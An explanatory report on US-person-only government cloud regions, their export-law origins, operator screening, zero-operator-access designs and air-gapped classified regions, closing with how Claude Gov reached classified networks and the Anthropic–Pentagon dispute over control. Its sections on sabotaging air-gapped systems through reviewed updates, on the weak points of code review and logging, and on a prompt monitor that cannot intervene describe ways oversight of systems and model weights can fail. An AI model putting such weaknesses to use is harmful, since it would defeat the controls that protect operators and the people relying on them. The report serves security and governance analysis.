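# US-person-only government cloud regions and what they show about who may administer frontier AI model weights

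## What is a US-person-only cloud region, and which rules led to it?

A cloud region is a set of data centres that a cloud provider runs as one unit, with its own access controls. Providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft have regions all over the world, and engineers of many nationalities keep them running. In a US-person-only region, the provider gives that work only to US citizens, or to the somewhat wider group that American export law calls US persons. The best-known examples, AWS GovCloud and Microsoft's Azure Government, are government regions, which hold sensitive but unclassified government work and export-controlled data. For Secret and Top Secret data, the government uses classified regions, which have no connection to the public internet and whose staff need security clearances.

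The practice of selecting cloud engineers by nationality comes from US arms-export law. Congress and the State Department wrote that law with blueprints and missile parts in mind, and it applies somewhat awkwardly to computers that customers rent and a cloud provider's employees maintain.

### What operators can reach

When a company rents a cloud server, the provider's staff maintain the machine. They replace failed disks, repair the network, and patch the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. These staff are operators, meaning employees or contractors with physical or logical access to the systems that run the service. Logical access means access through software, such as a login or a remote session. A programmer who writes code for the service but cannot get into the live systems is not an operator.

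The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets the US military's rules for cloud providers. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) says that provider staff typically have no approval to see customer information, but their duties can give them a way to access it, and some can also alter the security controls around it. The size of the risk depends on the type of service and the provider's own processes. Unlike a dishonest employee at one customer, a person with broad rights over the provider's hypervisor and storage systems could expose every customer who shares them.

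### Person, citizen, screened, cleared

Four descriptions of staff turn up in this field, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Foreign person* (2024), defines a "US person" for arms exports as a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", an immigration-law term that covers citizens, refugees and people with asylum. The definition also includes government bodies and companies incorporated to do business in the United States. "US person" is therefore a broader term than "US citizen", and everyone outside it is a foreign person.

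A screened employee is someone who has passed checks that the company makes or orders. Microsoft once published its checks for Azure Government operators, which *Raising the Bar* (Kramer, 2016) sets out in a table. The company verified US citizenship. Every two years, it searched the operator's Social Security number and criminal history and checked the name against three government lists of sanctioned or debarred parties. Every five years, operators underwent a fuller check, which included running their fingerprints against FBI databases. Operators who might have access to police data also went through state-level criminal justice screening.

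A cleared employee holds a security clearance, which means the person may see classified information. Only the government can grant a clearance, and it does so after investigating the person.

An engineer from India who holds a green card is a US person but not a US citizen. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1994) confirmed that all lawful permanent residents are US persons, whether or not they have applied for citizenship. Her employer alone decides whether to screen her, and it can check her criminal record as easily as anyone's. She cannot ordinarily get a security clearance, because the government reserves those for citizens. A colleague who also has an Indian passport but is on a temporary work visa is a foreign person. A newly hired US citizen is a US person even if nobody has screened or cleared them yet.

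### Exports that never leave the building

Two sets of regulations matter here. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover the equipment, software and technical data on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover a much broader range of commercial technology, including goods with both civilian and military uses.

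Under both ITAR and the EAR, disclosing controlled technical data to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. The two regimes differ on which country counts, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Under ITAR, the data is treated as exported to every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, and to any country where they are now a permanent resident. Under the EAR, only the most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency counts. An engineer who was born in Iran, later became a Canadian citizen and now works in Texas on a visa is therefore treated as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Iranian under ITAR. If the engineer had a green card, they would be a US person, and sharing the data with them would not be a deemed export. Stanford's *US Person* (2021) gives the general rule that only US persons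 may receive controlled items or information without an export licence, unless an exception applies.

If a defence contractor stores drawings of a missile part on a rented cloud server in Oregon, and one of the provider's operators is a foreign person with permission to open the file, the contractor may have made an unlicensed export even though the file never left Oregon. AWS's *US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* gives a strict version of the requirement, under which no non-US person may have physical or logical access to articles in an ITAR environment.

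AWS does not look at what its customers upload, so it does not know which files are the missile drawings and treats all customer data in GovCloud as if ITAR covered it. This extends a rule about particular documents to the whole region. Since any disk might hold controlled data, everyone who can access any disk has to be a US person.

### GovCloud, 2011

AWS opened GovCloud in 2011 for this reason. Its launch post, *New – AWS GovCloud (US) Region*, described a region on the west coast of the United States for government agencies and their contractors, with physical and logical access limited to US persons. More than 100 federal, state and local agencies were already using AWS's ordinary regions, but AWS had no way to promise a defence contractor that no foreign person could reach its files there.

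The post is candid about how little else was new. Apart from the US-person restriction, and a requirement that customers run their servers inside a private virtual network, AWS said it had made no other changes to its usual systems or practices. It had put a gateway at the door: "Please show your passport or green card before entering." The original US-person-only region, in other words, was an ordinary cloud with a nationality rule for the people near it. (AWS has since tightened the rule for its own staff, and citizens alone now run GovCloud.)

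The US government does not certify clouds as ITAR-compliant. As evidence of compliance, AWS commissioned an outside review of its compliance programme and received a favourable letter.

The restriction is much stricter for the provider than for the customer. According to *Maintaining U.S. International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) Compliance*, in the GovCloud user guide, AWS requires an account's owner to be a US person even if the account holds nothing under ITAR, but the owner can give logins to people who are not US persons. The customer is therefore responsible for keeping foreign persons away from controlled files, and a contractor that gives a login to the wrong employee can commit a deemed export even though only US citizens operate the region.

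### The encryption provision

For some years a US-person-only region was the obvious way to put export-controlled data in a cloud. The Commerce and State Departments later allowed encryption as another way. From 1 September 2016, the Commerce Department no longer counted sending or storing suitably encrypted EAR data as an export, even if the data sat on servers abroad. The State Department declined to make a similar change at the time, as Torres Trade Law's *End-to-End Encryption and a New Understanding of Technology and Software Export Controls* noted. It adopted one in an interim rule in December 2019 (Federal Register, 2019), which took effect on 25 March 2020, according to Crowell & Moring's *State Department Publishes Long Awaited Cloud Computing Rule*.

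The current ITAR text, in the eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, sets conditions under which sending or storing data does not count as an export. The data must be unclassified. It must stay encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's, either to a federal cryptographic standard or at a strength comparable to 128-bit AES, a common cipher. No third party may receive the means of decryption. The recipient must be the sender, a US person in the United States, or someone with a licence or other approval. Nobody may deliberately send the data to, or store it in, a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. If all these conditions are met, the ability to access the encrypted data is not in itself a release, so a foreign operator can maintain a disk holding encrypted missile drawings without an export taking place.

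That works well for storage but less well for computing, because a server generally has to decrypt data before processing it. AWS has described how one aerospace and defence customer handled this when it wanted to run ITAR work, including AI, in ordinary US regions, where operators are not necessarily US persons. The customer switched off any feature that might store data abroad and kept everything encrypted on disk and in transit, under keys that AWS's staff cannot extract. It accepted that most services would briefly decrypt data in memory while working on it, partly because some of AWS's core systems have zero operator access, a design that gives the provider's staff no technical means of reading customer data.

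This is one customer's legal reading, passed on by a company that sells cloud services, with advice to consult a lawyer. The regulation covers "sending, taking, or storing" but does not list processing. So for data in memory, the argument seems to rest less on the encryption provision than on the idea that an operator who cannot read the memory has received nothing. That position is reasonable if the design works as AWS describes. But it makes compliance depend on an engineering claim, which is harder for an outsider to verify than the operators' status, which an auditor can check against passports.

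### FedRAMP and the impact levels

ITAR alone therefore no longer leads every contractor with unclassified data to use a government region, though procurement rules still lead many to do so.

The basic set of rules is FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which gives federal agencies a common way to assess cloud services. An accredited outside assessor tests the provider against a standard list of security controls, called a baseline, and agencies can reuse the result. The relevant baselines are Moderate and High. FedRAMP requires providers to screen their staff, but it does not by itself exclude foreign persons. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) accepts any service with a Moderate or High authorisation for the military's least sensitive data, and it places no restriction on nationality at that level.

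The nationality rule comes from what the Defense Department adds. The department sorts cloud data into impact levels (IL), numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6, and ties each to a rule about who may have access to the systems. Data above Secret falls outside the scale. The January 2025 edition of DISA's guide set these minimums:

| Level | Data | Who may have access | Background investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
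| IL2 | Public data and other unclassified data without special controls | Anyone, including foreign persons | Tier 1 |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | US persons | Tier 2 |
| IL5 | Controlled information that needs more protection; unclassified national security systems | US persons | Tier 2, or Tier 4 with access to customer data |
| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | US citizens | Tier 3 with a Secret clearance, or Tier 5 where misconduct could do government-wide damage |

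The tiers are grades of federal background investigation. Tiers 1, 2 and 4 are for positions of public trust, and Tiers 3 and 5 are for national security work, so a higher tier is not always for national security. At IL5, the 2025 guide also made an allowance for just-in-time access, which is administrator rights granted for one task and a short time. The administrator doing the work could have a Tier 2 investigation as long as the supervising administrator had a Tier 4.

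Under Defense Department rules, the green-card holder from India could therefore work on an IL4 or IL5 system but not an IL6 one. A provider that employs only citizens at IL4 and IL5 exceeds the guide's requirements.

DISA has since tightened its investigation requirements in the SRG edition of 30 June 2026, which followed a 2025 dispute over foreign engineers' work on military systems. According to *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), an analysis by the compliance consultancy InfusionPoints, a Tier 3 investigation is now the minimum for everyone with system access at IL4, IL5 and IL6. The new edition also classes all provider staff with access to the information systems as administrators, so a support contractor or an on-call developer may need the same investigation as the engineer with the master password. IL6 staff must still also have citizenship and eligibility for classified access, since a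 Tier 3 investigation does not grant a clearance.

InfusionPoints sells help with these assessments and has some interest in making them sound demanding, but its main complaint is persuasive. A provider can check passports right away, but a Tier 3 investigation depends on government sponsorship, contract terms and a queue that the provider does not control. The consultancy wants the department to phase the requirement in.

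### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the very large collection of numbers that make it up. Training adjusts each number slightly, over and over, until the model's output improves. For a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), this takes enormous amounts of computing, but copying the finished weights takes very little. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The weights sit in storage systems and in the memory of the chips that run the model. Like cloud operators, the people who administer these systems may have no reason to copy the weights, but their job can give them access. Encryption helps protect the stored copies, but, as with the missile drawings, the data ordinarily has to be decrypted before the chips can compute with it. A developer therefore still has to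 decide which people to trust with the machines, a decision cloud providers have been making by nationality since 2011.

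## How do AWS GovCloud and Azure Government decide who may operate them?

AWS allows only US citizens to operate GovCloud. Microsoft promises Azure Government customers that only "screened US persons", a slightly broader group, will have access, though it also checks its operators' citizenship. Both companies have changed their wording over the years and left some of the older wording online, so customers may find different answers on different pages.

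### AWS's rule

AWS (2011) opened GovCloud with a rule that admitted any US person, so a green-card holder could have worked there. By 2018, when it opened a second GovCloud region in the eastern United States, AWS described the operators as US citizens on US soil, though the holder of a customer's main account still only had to be a US person. In its current user guide, AWS still says it limits physical and logical administrative access to staff who are US citizens.

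In its GovCloud FAQ, AWS says that US citizens maintain the regions, but a few answers later it still uses the older phrase, calling GovCloud a "U.S. persons only" environment. The two statements are compatible, and the broader phrase fits account holders. But the citizenship rule applies to an engineer with a green card who wants a GovCloud operations job.

AWS gives no reason in either place for requiring citizenship, which is stricter than the rules it must meet. ITAR accepts permanent residents, and so does the Defense Department at IL4 and IL5, the levels for which GovCloud has authorisation. Convenience may be part of the reason, because a US passport is enough to prove citizenship and a citizen can later move to work in a classified region.

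AWS discloses little about how it screens GovCloud operators beyond the citizenship requirement. AWS reports that an independent assessor has audited the environment for controls that support export compliance, and government customers can request the FedRAMP documents. But the user guide and the FAQ don't list the checks an operator goes through, or explain how AWS verifies citizenship, how often it repeats a criminal-record search, or how many people have access. It is also unclear whether "AWS personnel" includes outside contractors, such as those who service the cooling. Since GovCloud holds IL4 and IL5 data, its operators must also meet the Defense Department's investigation requirements, but customers have to infer this from the department's own guide.

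### Microsoft's promise and Microsoft's practice

Microsoft publishes much more, and what it publishes is less consistent. In its contracts, Microsoft commits to storing Azure Government customers' data in the United States and to limiting potential access to the systems that process it to screened US persons. When Azure Government became ready for ITAR work, Microsoft made its ITAR commitments only in an amendment to the customer's contract, so not every customer got the full promise at first.

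Microsoft's descriptions of its screening are narrower than the promise, and they differ on who is screened. In its security guidance for Azure Government, Microsoft says that it validates the US citizenship of all support and operations staff before they get access to the systems. Elsewhere in the same guidance, it applies the citizenship check to personnel who could access customer data while troubleshooting, a smaller group. The broadest description is on a page about background checks, where Microsoft says it verifies the citizenship of every employee with physical or logical access to the environments that run US government services.

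Probably the contract sets a minimum and citizenship is the company's current practice. If so, Microsoft could admit green-card holders without breaching the contract. It may have done so for a while. Microsoft's *Managing export controls in Azure and Azure Government* (2019) lists "verification of U.S. persons" where the 2016 table and the current guidance both list citizenship, though the paper may simply repeat the contract's phrase. A customer who needs citizens, rather than just US persons, would do well to get that in writing.

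### The checks one by one

The 2016 table, which Kramer published, is now out of date. Microsoft's current guidance is undated, but it uses the newer name for the federal investigation and no longer gives a five-year cycle for it.

| Check | 2016 | 2019 | Current guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | US citizenship | US persons | US citizenship |
| On hiring | Not listed | Education and seven years of employment | The same, plus criminal-record and sanctions searches |
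| Microsoft's cloud check | Every two years | Every two years | Every two years |
| Federal investigation | National Agency Check with Law and Credit, every five years | The same check, once a sponsoring agency signs a contract | Tier 3, once a sponsoring agency signs a contract |
| State criminal-justice check | Each state checks and approves staff itself | Once Microsoft has an agreement with the state | Once Microsoft has an agreement with the state |

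Microsoft runs the same initial checks on everyone it hires for Azure in the United States, whether or not they will work on Azure Government. It confirms their highest degree and seven years of employment, then runs the criminal-record and sanctions searches listed in the 2016 table, looking back seven years for convictions.

For government work, the engineer must then prove citizenship with an unexpired US passport, the only document Microsoft accepts. Microsoft's background screening company validates the passport, and the result goes into the personnel records. A citizen without a passport may have to apply for one to get the job.

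The cloud background check repeats the criminal-record and sanctions searches every two years. Microsoft has linked it to the data-centre doors and to the system that grants remote access, so an engineer who lets the check expire loses access until they renew it. This is better than relying on a manager to remember the date. The citizenship check happens only once, on hiring.

Two further checks depend on governments. The first concerns criminal-justice information, such as police records. Once Microsoft has signed an agreement with a state, the relevant operators give fingerprints for a search of the FBI's database and undergo a criminal-records and credit check. For Microsoft 365's government service, a state-designated official decides who passes, so a state can reject one of Microsoft's own engineers.

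The other is the Tier 3 investigation, which replaced the National Agency Check with Law and Credit. The engineer fills in Standard Form 86, the federal questionnaire for national security positions, and the government investigates. Microsoft says it now screens all its operators at this level, but according to its table, the investigation begins only after a sponsoring agency has signed a contract. The guidance does not explain what a new hire may do in the meantime. In June 2026 the Defense Department made Tier 3 the minimum for IL4 and IL5, which Microsoft's stated policy already met.

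### Which jobs the rules cover

People who replace disks and connect cables in a data centre can do damage without a password. Both providers' nationality rules cover physical access, so they apply to these workers too. Azure Government has its own hardware, behind biometric readers and cameras. Microsoft's general screening standard, which also applies to ordinary Azure, covers anyone who can get into a data centre, a locked cage or a server rack. Microsoft makes suppliers responsible for checking contractors' backgrounds before each placement, and in the United States they must use Microsoft's preferred screening service.

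The rules were plainly meant for engineers with production access, meaning a way into the live systems. They apply to anyone with that access, whatever their job title. Two people on the same storage team may do identical work for ordinary Azure, but only a US citizen can get into Azure Government.

AWS long made an exception for support staff. It might assign a GovCloud customer's case to an engineer outside the United States, and a US-based colleague would step in if the case required access to restricted resources. In 2026, AWS announced that technical cases would go by default to its own full-time employees who are US citizens working in the United States. It promised "every reasonable effort" to keep each case with them from start to finish. In a shorter notice about the same change, dated 25 June, AWS (2026) dropped that qualification and said US citizens handle the support "exclusively".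 A cautious customer will rely on the weaker promise. Billing questions still go through the customer's ordinary AWS account, and people outside the GovCloud team may answer them.

Some AWS documentation is out of date. The FAQ still describes support engineers abroad, and on the sign-up page for GovCloud support, AWS offers US citizens only for cases that require them. More importantly, the user guide lists support cases among the things that may leave the region. According to the guide, support engineers in AWS's ordinary commercial regions can open GovCloud cases, and AWS tells customers not to put export-controlled data in them. A missile engineer who pastes part of a design file into a support ticket has put it outside the US-citizen boundary. Azure Government has a similar gap, and Microsoft warns customers not to put sensitive information in server and database names.

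Microsoft requires support staff to be US citizens before they can access Azure Government systems, so a foreign product specialist could still give advice without logging in.

### Developers who cannot log in

Azure Government uses the same underlying technologies as the worldwide Azure service, and AWS said when it launched GovCloud that it had changed almost nothing except who could have access. The programmers who write this shared code may be of any nationality and work anywhere. Microsoft says that staff who develop its online services "may" face extra screening for particular roles, which does not amount to a citizenship requirement. AWS's citizenship rule covers administration, with no mention of who writes the software.

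The providers defend using foreign programmers' code in these regions on the grounds that the programmers can't deploy it themselves. At Microsoft, different people request, approve and deploy each change. AWS's Nitro server system goes further. AWS vice president Anthony Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that Nitro machines run only tested and signed software, delivered by an automated deployment service. No employee can put code on a machine directly. AWS can therefore use a foreign programmer's code in GovCloud, after others have tested and approved it, without giving the programmer access to the region.

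This restriction stops the programmer from browsing a customer's files. But the programmer's code may handle those files, and a malicious change that got through review would run in all regions that received the update, even with US citizens operating those regions. The nationality rule doesn't protect against such a change, so customers depend on the review to catch it.

Google treats access to customer data by its staff differently from access by its software. Its Access Transparency log shows customers when Google staff looked at their content. According to Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions*, the log omits access by Google's standard automated systems and code, provided that the code has gone through authorisation and security review. The exclusion is sensible because a storage service accesses its customers' data constantly, and a log of every access would be useless. However,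 customers therefore cannot use the log to check what the reviewed code does.

The distinction between developers and operators is hard to maintain when something breaks, because the person who wrote a component is often the one who can repair it. A developer who joins the on-call rota and receives a login has become an operator, and the Defense Department's June 2026 rules treat such a person as an administrator. If the developer is a foreign person, the provider can keep them out or use escorted access, in which an authorised person carries out or watches over the work.

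### The customer's own users

The owner of a GovCloud account must be a US person, but the customer's other users do not have to be. These include the users of any application the customer builds there, so a state agency could run a public website on GovCloud and serve visitors from any country.

AWS also requires customers with ITAR data to be registered with the State Department's defence trade office, have full export privileges and maintain an effective compliance programme. If the government revokes those privileges, the customer must remove the controlled data immediately.

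Microsoft also does not limit the regions from which customers or their users may access or move data, according to its *Azure support for export controls*, and it does not inspect or approve what customers run. So "US-person-only" describes only the provider's staff.

### What an operator can do after passing the checks

Microsoft denies operators access to customers' data by default, even if they meet the citizenship and background-check requirements. It says that running Azure does not require this access. Most support cases do not require it either, because engineers work mainly from logs.

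Suppose a customer's database in Azure Government fails and a Microsoft engineer cannot find the cause in the logs. To get access, the engineer needs an incident on record that gives the reason. Someone with authority approves the request, and the system issues temporary credentials with only the permissions the repair needs. The engineer logs in with a smartcard from a Secure Admin Workstation, Microsoft's name for a computer with a fixed set of software on which the engineer has no administrator rights. The system logs the session, and access ends when the work is finished. The main advantage of this just-in-time access is that a thief who steals an engineer's ordinary password gets very little when no access has been approved. An outside auditor reports on whether Microsoft has these procedures in place.

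Microsoft says its controls on insiders are the same in ordinary Azure and Azure Government. The government cloud adds the extra screening, separate hardware and a separately run network. Ordinary Azure customers therefore get much of the protection against a curious or dishonest operator without any restriction on operators' nationality.

Customer Lockbox lets customers approve or refuse Microsoft's requests to access their data. The analyst Wes Miller (2026) explains in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* that a request goes to the owner of the affected subscription or to the administrators of the customer's whole Azure account. They can see the support ticket behind the request, and a refusal ends it. The feature costs nothing extra, but the customer needs a Microsoft support plan and has to switch it on.

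Lockbox also has gaps. Miller notes that it does not cover every Azure service, and that Microsoft can gain access without asking during an emergency or in response to a legal demand such as a warrant. An engineer may also come across customer data by accident. Microsoft's guidance for Azure Government lists Lockbox among the shared controls but gives its availability as "all Azure public regions", so a government customer should confirm that it works for the services they use. The staffing rule helps most in an emergency, because even if an engineer enters without the customer's approval, the customer knows that Microsoft has screened that engineer and checked their citizenship.

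### Removing the operator's access altogether

AWS designed Nitro, which it introduced in 2017, so that operators can never look at data on the servers that customers rent. Just-in-time access, by contrast, is meant for cases where an operator has to look at the data. AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro machine, read the memory of a customer's server, or read the encrypted storage attached to it. AWS did not build a master login, even for its most senior operators. Operators do maintenance by sending commands through a small set of administrative interfaces. The system authenticates and logs each command, and none of the commands can return customer data.

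The design sometimes prevents AWS's engineers from examining a subtle fault on the machine where it happened. If the customer asks, they have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. AWS calls such cases rare and thinks the tradeoff is worthwhile. Because nobody can inspect the system from inside after its release, AWS has to test it more thoroughly beforehand.

AWS engaged the consultancy NCC Group in the last quarter of 2022 to review Nitro's architecture and the security claims AWS made for its interfaces (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would compromise those claims, which include that no employee can log in to the underlying machine and that the system always logs access to the administrative interfaces. AWS paid for the review, as is normal for such work. A bigger limitation is that an architecture review assesses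 whether a system would keep operators out if built as described, so it cannot establish that every machine in GovCloud matches the description today.

AWS has since added a stronger kind of evidence for one component. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, by AWS vice president Ali Saidi, reports a formal verification of software that keeps customers' virtual machines apart from one another and from AWS's operators. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code behaves as specified in every possible state, whereas testing can cover only some of them. The proof shows, among other things, that no unauthorised party can read a virtual machine's private data. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, and so far it covers the basic operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. AWS offers the component on servers with its Graviton5 processor, so most older machines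 still depend on the earlier design and the NCC review. AWS also plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs, which would help outsiders who are reluctant to take the company's word.

Even if Nitro works as AWS describes, GovCloud still needs citizens, partly because the design does not cover everything. AWS claims zero operator access for "some" of its core systems, and names its rented servers, its Lambda service for running small programs and its Kubernetes service for managing groups of programs. For other services, the customer depends more on permissions, the people who hold them, and logs. Operators who cannot read data may still be able to interrupt a service. The Defense Department's rule also depends on who has access to the systems, so a provider cannot satisfy it by proving that its foreign staff would see nothing useful.

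### Google's version

Google obtained the same military authorisation, IL5, from DISA in 2022 without building a separate government region. Its Assured Workloads product uses software to restrict a customer's projects inside Google's ordinary US regions. Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* says that the product does not depend on physical infrastructure distinct from the public cloud. Google lists ten US regions for IL5 work.

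The customer chooses a package of controls, such as IL4, IL5 or ITAR. The software then keeps the customer's data in US locations and limits the customer's developers to approved services. When the product launched, Google Cloud's *Compliance without compromise* said that customers could limit access by Google's support staff according to citizenship, location and background checks. One set of controls now determines which Google employees may see customer data during a support action, and another determines who may take on the support case.

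For IL4, Google Cloud's *Personnel data access and support controls* requires staff to be US persons who have completed a Single Scope Background Investigation, the older name for the investigation behind a Top Secret clearance. This is a deeper investigation than Microsoft's Tier 3, although Google accepts permanent residents where Microsoft checks for citizenship. Google also lets staff without the relevant approval work in escorted sessions for some packages, according to Google Cloud's *Assured Workloads*.

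Google has controls similar to Microsoft's. Its staff have no access to customer data by default, and Google Cloud says that privileged access needs a logged business reason. Access Approval lets the customer refuse requests for certain kinds of data, much as Lockbox does.

AWS and Microsoft keep government customers on separate infrastructure and control who may access it, so a mistake in one permission setting isn't enough to let someone in. Google uses shared infrastructure, so it has to identify the protected data correctly, keep it encrypted, and apply the right staff rule each time someone asks for access. Google's IL5 authorisation is good evidence that this approach can satisfy a demanding customer, but the Defense Department's newer requirement may be harder to meet. If everyone with access to the information systems needs a Tier 3 investigation, a provider whose government and commercial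 customers share machines could have to investigate many more people, depending on where the department draws the boundary of the system.

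## How do the classified regions differ?

Customers and operators can reach GovCloud and Azure Government over the internet. The classified regions are not connected to the internet, so their cleared operators work in secure buildings, on machines attached to a classified network. Much of the software these operators install still comes from people who have neither a clearance nor US citizenship.

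### The regions and their operators

AWS built the first classified region. It signed a contract, reportedly worth $600 million, with the US intelligence agencies in 2013, and its first Top Secret region went live the following year. According to AWSInsider's *AWS Launches 'Secret' Cloud Region for Government Spooks* (2017), AWS essentially copied its public cloud into a highly secured, on-premises environment that only the intelligence community could use. "On-premises" usually means the customer's own site, which suggests that the government controlled the building and AWS ran the cloud inside it.

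A Secret region followed in 2017. AWS has since added a second region at both the Secret and Top Secret levels, most recently Secret-West in late 2025. AWS says that cleared US citizens support the Top Secret cloud around the clock. Cleared companies, such as defence contractors, can now also rent space in the Secret cloud for their own classified work.

Microsoft has three Secret regions, each more than 500 miles from the others and operated by cleared US citizens, according to its *Azure Government for national security*. Its Top Secret regions opened to customers in August 2021. Redmondmag (2021) reported that Azure's classified clouds have their own data centres, network fibre and staff of US citizens. Carahsoft, a Microsoft reseller, adds in *Technical Comparison & Benefits* that the Top Secret sites are at undisclosed locations in the continental United States and that only cleared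 citizens run them.

Google and Oracle also sell classified cloud services. In December 2022, the Defense Department chose all four companies for its Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract for cloud services at every classification level. Oracle builds isolated regions, much as AWS and Microsoft do. Google's air-gapped product, a version of Google Distributed Cloud, runs on hardware that the customer can keep in its own building, with no connection to Google. The customer or a contractor can operate it, so the operators may not be Google employees.

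### Clearances and the air gap

An air-gapped system has no ordinary network link to less trusted networks. It can still be connected to trusted ones. Azure's Secret regions connect directly to the government's classified networks, and an agency without such a connection can use a private line. Many people can therefore use a classified region, but only from inside a separate set of networks with its own rules about who may join.

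Providers often cite two intelligence-community directives when they describe these regions. ICD 503 governs how an agency assesses and approves an information system. ICD 705 sets standards for the rooms where people handle intelligence material, including how to build them and control entry. To repair something in a Top Secret region, an engineer usually has to travel to one of these rooms and leave their phone outside.

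The Defense Department's IL6 rules cover data only up to Secret. People who work with Top Secret data need a Top Secret clearance, and intelligence work usually also requires approval for "sensitive compartmented information". Agencies grant this approval for particular programmes, and some also require a polygraph test.

### One software update, from developer to operator

When Microsoft announced its Top Secret regions, its executives said that consistency among the versions of Azure made it easier to write code anywhere and then promote it, as *Microsoft launches Azure Government Top Secret cloud to handle classified data* reported. Customers benefit because they can build an application on an unclassified system first. Microsoft very likely does the same with Azure's own code, since rewriting a whole cloud with cleared programmers would be extremely expensive. Some development does happen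 on air-gapped networks. Amazon's *Security on a global scale*, a recruiting page for cleared staff, describes a team that both develops and deploys tools there.

The providers disclose little about how their updates cross the gap. The steps below follow general practice for classified networks, and the details will differ between providers.

Suppose a developer in Dublin with no clearance fixes a fault in a cloud storage service. She works on an ordinary company network, and colleagues review the change. An automated system builds the program and signs it digitally so that recipients can check who released it and whether anyone has altered it since. The provider normally installs the update in some commercial regions first, because any fault in it will probably show up there.

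A release team then packages the update for the classified region. An installer behind an air gap can't download other components it needs from the internet, so the team has to put everything into the package, including code the provider took from outside open-source projects.

Someone authorised to move files between networks scans the package for malware. This person may carry it across on a disc or send it through a cross-domain system, a guarded link that accepts only approved file types. Some of these links use a data diode, hardware that carries data in only one direction. In an optical diode, the unclassified side has a transmitter and no receiver, so nothing can come back along the same fibre.

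On the classified side, staff check the signature, scan the package again and add it to a local store of approved software. A cleared operator installs the update on test machines, then on a few live ones, then on the rest. If the update fails, the developer in Dublin does not automatically get an error report. The region's logs may contain classified information, so someone has to review them before they leave the region.

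### Theft and sabotage

The air gap protects much better against theft than against sabotage. If the developer hides code in the update to collect secrets, that code can't send them over the internet, so she would need an accomplice inside or a flaw in the transfer system to get them out.

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to a popular network-management product. The updates carried the company's genuine signature, so they would have passed a signature check. But the code contacted internet servers for instructions, which a working air gap would have prevented. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, carried its instructions with it, so it was able to damage Iranian uranium centrifuges on an isolated network.

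A malicious cloud update could similarly corrupt data or stop a service on a chosen date, without sending anything out. Malware scanners are best at finding code that resembles known malware, but a deliberate flaw in a storage service may look like an ordinary mistake. The operator's clearance helps little, because she did not write the program she is installing and probably has no time to read it. Cleared staff can refuse an update or test it for longer, but, as in GovCloud, they depend on the earlier code review.

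### How Claude reached classified networks

Frontier models enter classified networks in much the same way, as finished products from outside. The best-documented case is Claude, Anthropic's model family, because Anthropic and the Pentagon have fought over it in court.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*, Claude reached classified networks through Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic trains for national-security work. Claude Gov is less likely than the standard models to refuse to handle classified documents.

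The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how a new version of Claude reaches the department. Anthropic cannot patch Claude the way a software company patches a program, so it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one. Anthropic supplies that model to the department or to a main contractor and has no further part in the deployment.

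Cloud providers and the department then run security tests and evaluate the model's behaviour. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with earlier results and with human responses. Anthropic answers their questions and requests but does not run or supervise the evaluation. Once the department approves the model, it enters operational use, and its weights do not change until the next replacement.

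Anthropic cannot then change the model, shut it down or see what users ask it. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene. Anthropic's staff may hold Top Secret clearances, which the department granted after 18 months of vetting, but a clearance does not give them access to the system.

Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, who has a strong incentive to present the company as harmless. But the government did not rebut his account and relied on his description of the testing in its own argument, which makes the evidence stronger.

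This leaves the weights with people who do not work for Anthropic. Whoever administers the machines, whether at the contractor, the cloud provider or the department, can presumably access the stored files. If the machines are in an AWS or Microsoft classified region, the provider's operators are cleared US citizens. Anthropic has to trust the administrators with a copy that it can't recall or monitor. Its limits on how the military uses Claude exist only in a contract, and it has no technical means of enforcing them.

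In March 2026 the department ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, so this arrangement may have changed or ended there.

### The dispute over control

The removal order followed an argument about those contractual limits. The department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its systems.

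The Pentagon's first argument was that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in a memo of 2 March that the company could try to disable the model or change its behaviour. Two weeks later, he told the California court in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter the department's use of Claude or shut it off.

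Anthropic answered this in filings to two courts. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), submitted to the federal appeals court in Washington on 22 April, the company said that after deployment on classified systems it has no access to Claude, cannot see how the military uses it, and has "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence it". It acknowledged in the same brief that it can influence a model before deployment.

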